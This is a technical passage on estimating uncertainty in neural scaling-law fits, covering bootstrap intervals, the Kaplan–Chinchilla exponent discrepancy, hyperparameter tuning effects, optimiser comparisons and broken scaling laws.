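Besiroglu and colleagues could find these errors because the figure happened to contain the data. Many other fits are harder to check. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 45 fitted a quantified scaling law, but many left out details that a reader would need to repeat the fit:

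| Information provided | Papers (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definition of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Most papers that stated the number of data points per law used fewer than 50. A majority of the 51 papers surveyed did not meaningfully validate their law, and Li and colleagues name only four that used confidence intervals and measures of fit to do so. The survey measures reporting rather than accuracy, so a poorly documented fit may still be right.

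Some papers from 2026 do give intervals, but an interval can be easy to misread. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) draws 90 percent of the observations without replacement, refits the law, repeats this 100 times, and takes the narrow range of the results as evidence of stability. But any two of these samples share most of their observations, so their fits would be similar even if the data were very noisy. For the average of $n$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$, a subsample of size $m$ has an average that varies around the full average with variance

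$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

With $m = 0.9n$, this is $\sigma^2/(9n)$, a ninth of the true variance $\sigma^2/n$. Fitted parameters behave much like averages when there are many runs, so these intervals should be about three times as wide as they are. The shortcut narrows intervals far too little to explain the Chinchilla interval, which was too narrow by a factor of about 46.

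### Choosing what to resample

The bootstrap assumes that the items it resamples are independent, but losses from the same run are correlated. According to Li and colleagues, a common reason for fitting several checkpoints per run is to get acceptable confidence intervals with a feasible amount of compute. But twenty checkpoints from one run contain much less information than twenty separate runs.

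Suppose each run contributes $k$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right],$$

while a bootstrap that treats them as independent estimates only $\sigma^2/k$. For 20 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9, the true variance is 18 times as large, so the standard error should be more than four times as large. The remedy is to resample whole runs and keep all the checkpoints of a run together.

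The same problem arises when several measurements share a model size. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, pretrained one language model at each of eight sizes, from about 12,000 to 6.3 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times per task with different random seeds, giving 40 scores per task. A bootstrap that resampled the 40 scores individually accounted only for the variation between fine-tuning seeds. If one pretraining run had turned out badly, all five of its scores would be low.

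Their solution was a hierarchical bootstrap. They drew eight sizes with replacement, then drew five scores with replacement for each chosen size, and fitted a line to those scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the fitted lines as the interval, which was considerably wider than the interval from the simple method. With only one pretraining run per size, they could not distinguish a lucky run from a real departure from the line, and the hierarchical method treats both as noise.

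Eight sizes are very few to resample. The chance that a resample leaves out the largest model, which has the most influence on a forecast, is $(7/8)^8$, or 34 percent. An alternative is to keep every scale and resample the residuals. *M3* (2026), a study of models trained on financial market data, did this 2,000 times for a grid of five model sizes and four token budgets. The 95 percent interval for $\alpha$ ran from 0.259 to 0.510, so the 20 losses constrained the exponent only loosely. *M3* notes that its intervals leave out run-to-run variation because each combination has only one loss. If the losses come from separate runs, that variation is in the residuals, but it is mixed with errors in the formula, and only repeated runs can separate the two.

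Plain residual resampling moves residuals between small and large runs, which is wrong if the two differ in noise. The "wild" bootstrap in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* avoids this by keeping each residual with its own run and randomly flipping its sign.

### Refitting every resample in full

Each resample should go through the same steps as the original data, including any automatic outlier removal and the search for a good starting point. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* starts each refit from the original solution and discards refits that fail. This saves time and does no harm if the optimiser converges and failures are rare. But if the failures are mostly resamples whose best fit lies far from the original solution, discarding them makes the interval too narrow. A quick check is to run the full grid of starting points on a few dozen resamples and see whether it finds lower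 minima.

The parameters from each refit also need to stay together. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the standard error of $B$ is 62 percent of its value, while that of $a$ is 3.5 percent. Combining the upper limits of every parameter's separate interval would give a curve far from all the data. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* resampled whole runs 1,500 times and plotted the parameters against one another. The curvature parameter was almost uncorrelated with the others, because no other part of the formula could produce the bend in the data. Such a plot shows which parameters the runs determine separately.

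### From parameters to a forecast

*Practical Scaling Laws* points out that the spread of the refits' predictions gives only a confidence interval, which is too narrow for a forecast. To get a prediction interval, one calculates the predicted loss at the target scale for each refit, adds a random error of the size seen between repeated runs, and takes percentiles of the results.

Noise between runs widens the prediction interval more near the data than far beyond it. If the noise is independent of the error in the fit, their variances add. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. Close to the data, where the refits' predictions might have a standard deviation of only 0.003, the combined standard deviation is 0.0085, almost three times as large. Far beyond the data, where the refits' standard deviation might be 0.03, the noise increases it by only about 3 percent.

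*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps its fitted laws fixed and resamples the held-out configurations, so its confidence interval shows how much the average error depends on which configurations were in the test. As the paper notes, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws.

### Allowing for a wrong formula

Every refit in a bootstrap uses the same formula, so if the formula has the wrong shape, all the refits share the error. For example, the forecast band in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* assumes a power law above a known floor, but a change in the data or the optimiser could alter the curve.

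The choice of runs can affect the result as much as the choice of formula. Li and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law separately to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and to runs with at least 22. Above $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the first fit put the optimal number of tokens per parameter below 18, and the second put it above 22. Resampling within either group would not have revealed this disagreement. Reporting forecasts from several reasonable formulas and selections of runs gives a rough idea of the uncertainty due to these choices, although the resulting range has no stated probability of containing the true value.

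*Practical Scaling Laws* uses conformal prediction to estimate the error of extrapolation from the ladder itself. The method sorts the runs by scale, fits the law to the smaller ones, predicts the larger ones and records the errors in log loss. The spread of these errors gives the width of the interval around the real forecast. Because the errors come from actual extrapolations, they include mistakes in the formula as well as noise.

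The method's guarantee requires the new error to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, so that each is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. Then a new error falls between the smallest and largest of $n$ recorded errors with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. A 90 percent interval therefore needs at least 19 errors, which is more than many ladders have. Exchangeability is also doubtful when the target requires a longer extrapolation than any of the rehearsals. Errors from predicting runs three times as large may be little help in estimating the error for a run 100 times as large.

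One can test any method of constructing intervals by counting how often the outcomes fall inside them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) did this for two versions of a neural network that forecasts language models' accuracy on tasks. Their 80 percent intervals contained 74.6 and 77.6 percent of the outcomes, so they were only slightly too narrow. However, good average coverage can hide poor coverage for the longest extrapolations.

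### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian forecast starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible curves before the data are taken into account. The data raise the probability of some curves and lower that of others, and the forecast is an average over all of them. The forecast can therefore allow for more than one formula if the prior includes them.

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a prior from curves that fall smoothly, curves that fall with one to three breaks, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. The last kind represents double descent, in which performance temporarily worsens as the model or dataset grows. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves and trained a transformer to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. For a real curve, the transformer returns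 a probability distribution for each later point in a single step, without fitting any parameters.

They compared the typical error, in percent, with ordinary fits to the same points:

| Curves | Number | Power law plus constant | Power law with breaks | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Language tasks | 44 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Large language model collection | 192 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
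| Double descent | 16 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

An earlier network of the same type, designed for learning curves, had an error of 2.9 percent on the large collection, so the new prior made little difference there. The new prior helped most with double descent. Simpler formulas did better on some very regular language curves, perhaps because the prior gave some probability to bends that those curves didn't have.

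The tests of the intervals are less encouraging. Lee and colleagues calculated the mean squared difference between the stated and actual coverage. Their network scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on the four groups in the table and had the best score on three of them. The square roots of these scores give a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because errors within one curve tend to go in the same direction, so a single curve can miss at every point. Even so, the network's 80 percent intervals can't be assumed reliable just because they are better calibrated than the alternatives.

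The network's uncertainty estimates can also guide the choice of new measurements. Lee and colleagues started from four points on a curve and repeatedly added the point where the network's prediction was most uncertain, and its predictions for the rest of the curve improved steadily.

Under the prior, if the visible part of an artificial curve ends on a falling segment, that segment continues to the end. A double-descent curve that has already had its rise also keeps falling. Lee and colleagues chose this restriction because almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, and allowing for one made the intervals excessively wide and the predictions poor. For an ordinary falling loss curve, the network's interval therefore describes the uncertainty about the current trend, assuming that the trend continues.

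## Training experiments that change the fitted exponent

Refitting the losses from existing training runs cannot reveal a flaw in the runs themselves, such as a badly chosen learning rate for every small model. A researcher can detect such a flaw with a controlled experiment, retraining the same series of models with one thing changed and checking whether the fitted exponent changes. The best-studied case is the disagreement over how the compute-optimal model size grows with compute.

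### From 0.88 to 0.50

Kaplan and colleagues first measured $N^* \propto C^{0.88}$. Their batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates, was too large for their small models, so they corrected for this by calculation and got 0.73, the exponent that people usually quote. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.50. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the uncorrected 2020 law gives an optimal size of 3.8 trillion parameters and the corrected law gives 0.8 trillion, while Chinchilla had 0.07 trillion. The 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

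Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their fitted exponent differed from Kaplan and colleagues' because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and usually falls towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all token budgets, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had fallen. Stopping at that point raises the loss, but nobody had shown that it changes the exponent.

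In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this and other explanations with over 900 training runs. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text collections. They started with a close imitation of the 2020 setup, then removed its peculiarities one at a time. The table gives the exponent of $N^*$ after each change, with 95 percent intervals. Each row keeps the earlier changes, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warm-up.

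| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) |

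The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their count of parameters and compute. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 percent for the largest models here and about 90 percent for the smallest.

Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. In the 2020 setup it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which is more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. These models needed extra tokens to get through warm-up, so the best choice at small budgets shifted toward smaller models trained on more tokens. This made the line of $N^*$ against compute steeper. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it has parameters.

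Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, but doing so lowered the exponent by only 0.03. In the last row, the exponent reaches 0.50 without any decay, so their explanation was wrong about the exponent.

The final change was to tune the training settings. With the 2020 batch size of about 524,000 tokens, compute-optimal small models received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in models of up to 108 million parameters, and extrapolated the trends to larger ones. They also tuned the setting that controls how long the optimiser averages past squared gradients.

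The effect of tuning seems to depend little on the order of the corrections. Tuning lowered the exponent on RefinedWeb by about 0.12 when it was the only correction, and by about 0.11 when the other two problems were already fixed. With tuning alone, the exponent was 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues got from an analytical correction for batch size.

None of the usual statistics would have revealed the problem, because a training recipe that handicaps small models smoothly produces a law that is smooth but wrong. $R^2$ was at least 0.993 in every row of the table. On RefinedWeb, the intervals for the first and last rows are only 0.03 and 0.01 wide, yet far apart. The optimal number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 across budgets in the imitation, and from 14 to 16 after all the corrections.

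One weakness of the experiment is that the tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter. If the tuned settings favour runs near that ratio at every size, they would push the optimum towards a constant ratio, which means an exponent of 0.5. Porian and colleagues think this unlikely, because the untuned settings already favoured long runs at small scale, so tuning for long runs should gain little. The concern does not apply to the fall from 0.84 to 0.60, which came before any tuning.

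### Counting the embedding table

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap between the fitted exponents 0.73 and 0.50 to how parameters were counted, and they trained almost no models to show this. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table from their count, while Hoffmann and colleagues included all parameters.

The table's size is proportional to the width of the network. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of other parameters, $n$, is proportional to the cube of the width. The total is then

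$$N = n + \omega n^{1/3},$$

and a fit to the Chinchilla model sizes gives $\omega \approx 47{,}000$. In very small models the second term dominates, so $A/N^{\alpha}$ behaves like a constant times $n^{-\alpha/3}$. Non-embedding compute is $C' = 6nD$, so the usual formula for the optimal split applies with $\alpha/3$ in place of $\alpha$:

$$n^* \propto (C')^{\beta/(\alpha/3+\beta)}.$$

With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, this gives 0.76 instead of 0.51. Between the two extremes, the relationship is not a power law, entirely because of the choice of which parameters to count. By Pearce and Song's formula, the local exponent rises to nearly 1 at about 2 million non-embedding parameters, then falls to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at a billion.

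To imitate the 2020 study, they simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion parameters excluding embeddings, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted Chinchilla values and 0.74 with the published ones. For loss against compute, fitting a power law with no irreducible loss to the same simulation gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 reported in 2020.

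They then trained five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In a second comparison, they varied the learning rate and counted all parameters throughout. Using one learning rate for all five models gave 0.58, while using the best rate for each model gave 0.49. Adding learning-rate decay gave 0.46 with one run length per model and 0.49 with several.

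These models are tiny and cover only a sixfold range, so the numbers are rough. But they support the larger study on its most doubtful point, because tuning moved the exponent towards 0.5 in runs with more than 100 tokens per parameter, far above the ratio of 20.

Counting accounts for nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's simulation, but it changes the exponent by only 0.13 to 0.17 in Porian and colleagues' experiments. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent, from which Kaplan and colleagues had already removed much of the batch-size error. The simulation also includes models far smaller than 5 million parameters, where the embedding table matters most, and leaves out warm-up, which clearly raised the exponent in the training runs. The close match to 0.73 from counting alone therefore looks partly coincidental. Porian and colleagues'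 experiments are the better guide to the size of each effect, since they used about a thousand times as much compute and roughly matched the original study's compute budgets.

### How uneven tuning steepens a curve

The same problem affects forecasts of the loss. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets, but hardly at all at large ones. Without these corrections, the losses are too high at small budgets and about right at large ones, so the fitted curve is too steep.

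The next table adds such a handicap to the earlier example loss curve, with $E = 1.7$ and $\gamma = 0.15$. The tuning gaps are invented values, but the largest is within the range that Porian and colleagues measured.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss if well tuned | Tuning gap | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 0.50 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 0.20 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 2.55 | 0.05 | 2.60 |
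| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| 10,000 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |

Suppose first that the analyst knows $E$ and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the reducible loss. The fitted exponent is 0.178 instead of 0.15. At 100 times the compute of the largest run, the line predicts a loss of 1.88, but a well-tuned model would reach 1.91 and would need three times as much compute to reach 1.88.

If the analyst also has to estimate $E$, the exponent estimate gets worse and the forecast errs in the other direction. Least squares on the five measured losses gives an exponent of about 0.21 and an irreducible loss of about 1.84. The fitted curve falls too fast at first and then flattens too early, so it predicts 1.95. All five losses are within 0.007 nats of this curve, which is less than the usual variation between random seeds. Plotting the residuals would not reveal the tuning gap, because the fitted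 parameters have absorbed it.

So uneven tuning makes the exponent too large in both fits, but knowing this is not enough to correct the forecast. Correcting it requires more training runs, for instance to tune the smallest models much more thoroughly and check whether their losses fall.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues measured how much hyperparameter tuning is enough. Hyperparameters are settings the experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate or batch size. The team chose random values for seven hyperparameters in each run and trained between 826 and 934 configurations at each of four model sizes, roughly 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the best losses and tested it on models with 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit.

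No scaling law was visible with only 4 configurations per size, and with 16 the law was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss (about 0.3 nats per token, if a token has four characters). At 134 million parameters, 28.1 percent did. The chance that a search of four configurations finds at least one this good is therefore

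$$1 - 0.921^4 = 28\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.719^4 = 73\%$$

respectively. A laboratory that gives every size the same number of attempts, which sounds fair, will still tune its large models better.

*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) gives a theory of how fast random search approaches the best possible loss. Near the best settings, the loss rises as the square of the distance from them. The settings whose loss is within $g$ of the best therefore fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{g}$. If $d$ hyperparameters effectively matter, the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to $g^{d/2}$, and so is the chance that a random configuration lands inside it. After $M$ attempts, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as $M^{-2/d}$, as long as the noise between seeds is small compared with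 that gap.

In the 2026 experiments, the estimate of $d$ fell to $1$ as models grew. All else being equal, about 14 attempts with $d = 1$ are as good as 100 attempts with $d = 2$, or almost 900 with $d = 3$.

The extra attempts are most needed at small model sizes, where they take little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters. Training 256 configurations at each of the four small sizes uses about a third as much compute as the billion-parameter run.

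When a short random search tries only a few configurations, the points scatter visibly, so the analyst can at least see that there is a problem. The failure that Porian and colleagues found is harder to notice. A fixed recipe that suits large models handicaps every small model to a similar degree, so the points lie on a clean curve with the wrong slope.

### What affects the forecast and what affects the split

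Lourie and colleagues also varied other parts of the method. Choosing the best hyperparameters separately for each combination of model size and token budget, instead of following one best run per size, halved the mean squared error on the 268-million-parameter models. Adding learning-rate decay cut the mean squared error by 98 percent, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Forcing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be equal changed little.

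Decay had almost no effect on the exponent in the other two studies, but those studies estimated the optimal split, not the loss. Decay can lower the losses on an IsoFLOP curve without moving its minimum. In the runs of Porian and colleagues, decay helped more as compute grew, so it changed the slope of the loss curve but barely changed the split. The 98 percent figure also compares two separate tests, in which Lourie and colleagues checked each law on large runs trained in the same way as the small ones. It therefore shows that losses after decay follow the formula more closely. It does not measure the error from predicting a large run with decay from small runs without it, which would probably be larger.

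Their finding that six different parameter counts each gave a reasonable law seems harder to reconcile with Pearce and Song. The counts, which variously include or exclude the embedding, the last layer and the cost of attention, differ greatly at this scale. From the dimensions they list, the last layer makes up 93 percent of the parameters in their smallest model (not counting the embedding table), 60 percent at about 32 million and 19 percent at 270 million.

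Both findings can be right, because a flexible formula can absorb a change of units. Between the smallest and largest models in the fit, size grows about 9-fold if the last layer counts and 55-fold if it does not. The logarithm of the first number is 0.56 times that of the second, so leaving out the last layer should multiply $\alpha$ by roughly 0.56. The predicted losses barely change as long as the analyst counts the target model in the same way. But if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal under the full count, the exponent for the optimal model size would go from

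$$\frac{1}{1+1} = 0.50 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{0.56+1} = 0.64.$$

The choice of parameter count may matter little for forecasting the loss but a great deal for recommending a model size. Lourie and colleagues tested only the forecast, and over a fairly short extrapolation. The relation between the two counts is curved, so a longer extrapolation with the wrong count should also be inaccurate. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. For small models, it seems at least as sensible to count only the parameters in layers that use compute, as Porian and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues do by default.

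### The irreducible loss is still uncertain

Long extrapolations were unreliable even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs at the four smallest sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their irreducible losses, and so their long-range forecasts, differed widely.

Lourie and colleagues compared placing a transformer's normalisation layers before or after each block, and the result depended on how they fitted the irreducible loss. When each design had its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed beyond the tested range, after which normalising after each block had the lower predicted loss. When the two designs shared one irreducible loss, normalising before each block kept the lower predicted loss. The fits alone therefore could not decide between the designs. Lourie and colleagues reasonably preferred normalising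 before each block, because it did better near the data and was easier to tune.

### Comparing optimisers

Comparing optimisers poses the same difficulty. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* reports more than 250 runs with AdamW, the standard optimiser, and four newer ones: Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. The models had about 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

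Fitting the Chinchilla law separately for each optimiser gave values of $\alpha$ from 0.34 to 0.49 and of the irreducible loss $E$ from 1.80 to 2.11, although $E$ should depend on the text and not on the optimiser. The study measured stability by leaving out one run at a time and taking the standard deviation of the refitted parameters. This understates the uncertainty, because dropping one run out of about 25 changes the data very little, but even so the coefficient $A$ for SOAP was $2{,}175 \pm 4{,}723$. The usual jackknife correction multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 5 here. After that correction, the differences in $\alpha$ between optimisers are no longer convincing.

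The study's alternative fits all five parameters to the AdamW runs and keeps them fixed. Each other optimiser then gets only two parameters of its own:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}.$$

A $\rho_D$ of 2 means that the optimiser does as well as AdamW would with twice the data. The values of $\rho_N$ were all close to 1, while $\rho_D$ for Muon was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on the other. The separate fits used three more parameters per optimiser than the shared law, which improved the fit but made the predictions worse. The shared law's reported errors in fitting the runs were 3 to 27 times those of the separate fits. But when both methods used only models below a billion parameters to predict the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the shared law had less than half the error for every optimiser.

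The shared law assumes that all optimisers have the same exponent, so fitting it cannot test whether their exponents differ. Tuning could also favour one optimiser, since the study searched most hyperparameters only at 50 million parameters and afterwards adjusted only the learning rate. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists conflicting earlier results for Muon, from a saving of nearly half the compute at large scale to a speedup of only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Uneven tuning could make a saving appear either constant or fading with scale, and these two patterns call for different decisions.

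*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) supports a constant-factor saving in compute. It fitted pure power laws in compute for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and all three exponents were about 0.05. At a loss of 2.635, Muon and the modified Muon needed 1.55 and 2.01 times less compute than AdamW. But agreement to two decimals is a weak test when the exponents are this small. Exponents of 0.048 and 0.053 both round to 0.05, and over a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference between them changes the loss by 3.5 percent. At an exponent of 0.05, that change in loss is equivalent to a factor of two in compute, enough to double the larger saving or eliminate it.

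## Observed curves that change slope

Even well-tuned runs of increasing size can give a wrong forecast if the curve changes slope beyond the largest run. Four kinds of change look alike over a short range of a logarithmic plot but lead to different losses at larger scale.

A curve flattens as it approaches a floor because little reducible loss remains, even though the exponent of the reducible loss stays the same. When the curvature is gradual, as in metabolic scaling, the local exponent changes slowly across the whole range. A curve with a break switches from one power law to another around a particular scale. When a curve is non-monotonic, performance gets worse over part of the range as scale increases.

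In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), the local exponent for one family of small image-recognition networks fell smoothly from 0.23 below 100,000 parameters to 0.10 near 5 million. In a second family, it dropped sharply from 0.44 to 0.08 and then rose to 0.23 between neighbouring sizes, perhaps because layer widths must be whole numbers, so capacity grows in steps.

Many curves change slope near the start. On a multiple-choice test, small models that guess score at chance, and the curve stays flat until models are large enough to do better. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch may therefore be either the end of a curve that has reached its floor or a plateau before a sharp drop in error.

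In double descent, the best-known example of non-monotonic scaling, test error rises temporarily, usually around the model size that is just large enough to fit the training data.

### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can take all of these shapes:

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left[1+(x/d_j)^{1/f_j}\right]^{-f_j c_j}.$$

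Here $x$ is the scale and $y$ is the loss, error or score. The constant $a$ is the limit of $y$ as $x$ grows, $b$ sets the height of the curve, and $c_0$ is the exponent before the first break. The curve has $n$ breaks. Break $j$ happens around scale $d_j$ and adds $c_j$ to the exponent, and $f_j$ determines how gradual the break is.

With one break, the local exponent of $y - a$, counted as positive when the curve falls, is

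$$c_0 + c_1\,\frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad u = \left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}.$$

The scaling exponent starts at $c_0$, is halfway through its change at $x = d_1$, and ends at $c_0 + c_1$. The middle 80 percent of the change takes place between $u = 1/9$ and $u = 9$, where $u = (x/d_1)^{1/f_1}$, so $x$ grows by a factor of $81^{f_1}$ over that range. That factor is 3 when $f_1 = 0.25$ and 81 when $f_1 = 1$.

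In this example, $a = 0$, $b = 1$, and the exponent falls from 0.2 to 0.1 around a scale of 1,000, so $c_0 = 0.2$, $c_1 = -0.1$ and $d_1 = 1{,}000$.

| Scale | No break | Sharp break ($f_1 = 0.25$) | Gradual break ($f_1 = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.402 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.256 | 0.269 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

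At a scale of a million, both broken curves are twice as high as the unbroken one, but the gradual break gives more warning. At a scale of 100, it has already raised the curve by 1 percent, while the sharp break has raised it by only about 0.0003 percent.

Setting $c_0 = 0$ gives an initial plateau. If $c_0 + c_1$ is negative, the curve rises after the break, and a second break can turn it down again. Caballero and colleagues needed two such breaks to fit a double-descent curve for translation models.

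*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the formula to several inputs. A break then occurs where a product of powers of the inputs, such as $N^{p}D^{q}$, reaches a fixed value. The same break can therefore appear at different model sizes in ladders with different numbers of tokens per parameter.

### Extrapolation tests

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones on a public benchmark of scaling curves. They fitted each formula to the smaller scales and used it to predict the larger ones. The table shows the number of tasks on which each formula had the lowest error.

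| Formula | Image classification (72 tasks) | Language (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | 2 |
| Power law plus constant | 3 | 1 |
| The same with a shift in scale | 7 | 2 |
| The same with an initial plateau | 10 | 0 |
| Broken law | 50 | 15 |

Some of the differences were large. On one ImageNet task, the typical error was 0.7 percent for the broken law and about 13 percent for a power law plus a constant. But on one task from another image collection, the broken law's error was about 19 percent, while the pure power law's was 8 percent.

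The gain was small for language-model loss. On the five such curves in the benchmark, the power law plus a constant was off by at most about 0.2 percent, and it beat the broken law on one. Most of the evidence for breaks comes from error rates on particular tasks.

Caballero and colleagues concede that their formula can match any smooth function of one variable if it has enough breaks, and they defend it by how well it extrapolates. But a law with one break has six parameters, and each further break adds three. Many ladders have too few runs to determine that many parameters. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding out the few largest runs available for fitting and keeping the number that predicts those runs best, which leaves even fewer runs for the fit.

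Later comparisons have given mixed results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* compared ways of predicting benchmark accuracy from the loss and found that a broken law had a smaller error than a plain S-shaped curve on four of ten benchmarks and a larger error on the other six. The broken law's flexibility is also risky on non-monotonic curves. If the last observed segment is rising, the law extrapolates the rise forever, but Lee and colleagues note that such curves usually come down eventually.

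### How many runs reveal a break

A sharp break beyond the largest run does not affect any measured loss. All sizes and positions beyond that run fit the data equally well, so no fitting method can estimate either.

Caballero and colleagues found that their formula could extrapolate past a break only if the fitted data reached the break or went beyond it. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and averaged the results over more than 1,000 random seeds for each dataset size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. The formula could extrapolate this curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the position of the break. In a simulation without noise, it still needed points up to 415.

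A short calculation shows how many runs past a break are enough for a typical loss curve. Let $x$ be the logarithm of compute, and suppose the exponent falls by $\Delta$ at a known point $x_b$:

$$\log L = p - qx + \Delta\max(0,\,x - x_b) + \text{noise}.$$

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the least-squares estimate of the slope change $\Delta$ has standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the residual sum of squares from a straight-line fit of $\max(0, x_i - x_b)$ against $x_i$. A test at the 5 percent level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true $\Delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero for the estimate to pass that threshold four times in five.

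Suppose a ladder has ten runs, each with twice the compute of the one before, and a sharp break at the tenth. The noise is 0.27 percent, as in the 300-million-parameter runs. For comparison, the exponent relating total loss to compute is often about 0.05. The table shows how many more runs are needed to detect the break if compute keeps doubling with each run.

| Change in exponent | Position known | Ten possible positions | Position known, curvature allowed |
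|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 4 | more than 10 |
| 0.0025 | 6 | 9 | more than 10 |

Detecting a change of 0.005 in the exponent takes three runs past the break, the last with eight times the compute at the break. After only one run, the loss differs from the old trend by 0.35 percent, little more than the variation between seeds. At 100 times the compute at the break, the same change moves the loss by 2.3 percent. A laboratory whose largest run is just past a break may therefore see nothing unusual and still get a poor forecast.

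Analysts rarely know where a break is, so they usually try several positions and report the best one. The second column of results accounts for this. If there is no break, a test at one position gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Tests at neighbouring positions use mostly the same data, so the true rate is lower than 40 percent but still well above 5 percent.

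A simple correction divides the 5 percent false-positive rate among the ten candidate break positions, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. This threshold is somewhat too strict. A more exact method is to simulate many ladders from the unbroken fit, find the best break in each, and count how often it is at least as strong as the one in the real data.

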